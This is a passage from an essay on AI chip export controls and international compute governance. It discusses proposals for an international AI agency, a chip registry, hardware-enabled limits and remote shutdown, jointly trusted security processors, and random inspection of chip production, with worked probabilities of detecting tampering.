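Farrell and Newman's research also suggests that law matters. They compared the internet with the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments. The United States could make internet companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to order them to cut off other countries. In banking it could do both, so long as its allies agreed. To coerce others, a government therefore needs legal means as well as control of a hub. The Anthropic order shows that such legal limits may not last, since a single letter set aside BIS's long-standing position on cloud software.

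### What international control would change

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency would certify each country's rules for the largest training runs, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Governments would start with a registry that gave every chip a number, then track changes of ownership and carry out random audits.

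This would replace American officials' discretion with a condition that every country could read in advance. Malaysia would get its chips by regulating its data centres properly, and wouldn't have to wonder whether Washington also wanted investment or tariff cuts. But the United States could still refuse to export to a country that had met the condition, much as Reagan went outside CoCom in 1982. An agreement would need to require producers to supply certified countries as well as require buyers to follow the rules. The agency would also need some independence, or its largest members could bargain over certificates instead of licences.

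Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and want hardware that would refuse to run above a fixed limit on computing power, or that someone could shut down remotely if a cluster became too large. They say their plan doesn't assume the necessary political will exists. Such a system could stop a dangerous training run far more reliably than an export licence could. It would also be a more powerful instrument of coercion than any control officials have used so far, so it would matter a great deal who could operate it.

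Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, try to solve this problem in hardware. They would put a separate security processor beside each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing and enforce agreed rules. Rival countries would have to trust the processor, so the report discusses having them jointly examine an existing design or create a new one. If they trusted each other too little for that, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither side could then secretly tamper with the results by altering only its own part.

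Someone would also have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in every thousand for detailed inspection. If a saboteur slips *n* altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is

1 − 0.999^*n*

Random inspection would have about a 10% chance of detecting tampering if 100 devices were altered, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. It would therefore be good at catching anyone secretly training a large model, which takes thousands of chips. But it would almost certainly miss a single altered device, which Aarne and Petrie note might be enough to steal a powerful model.

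Shared control would remove one of the main objections to the Chip Security Act's location checks, that the US government alone would decide what to do with the results. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several parties to approve any change to the rules on the chips, so that no government could quietly turn a safety check into a sanction. Countries outside the main blocs would still have to trust those blocs not to collude. Poland and Malaysia, for example, might reasonably doubt that a system run by the US and China would protect their interests.

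Hardware also can't guarantee future chip sales. It could stop a government from switching off chips that another country already owned, but the United States could still withhold the next generation, and old chips lose their value quickly. Only a binding promise to supply new chips would address that risk.

American officials would give up a great deal of freedom under any of these plans, and they have little reason to do so while they control the chip supply. They would have more reason if they expected to lose that control, because they could trade a temporary advantage for lasting rules. Belfield thinks the institutions may take years or decades to build. If Ansari is right that the concentration of chipmaking won't last, the United States may have much less to offer by the time those institutions are ready.
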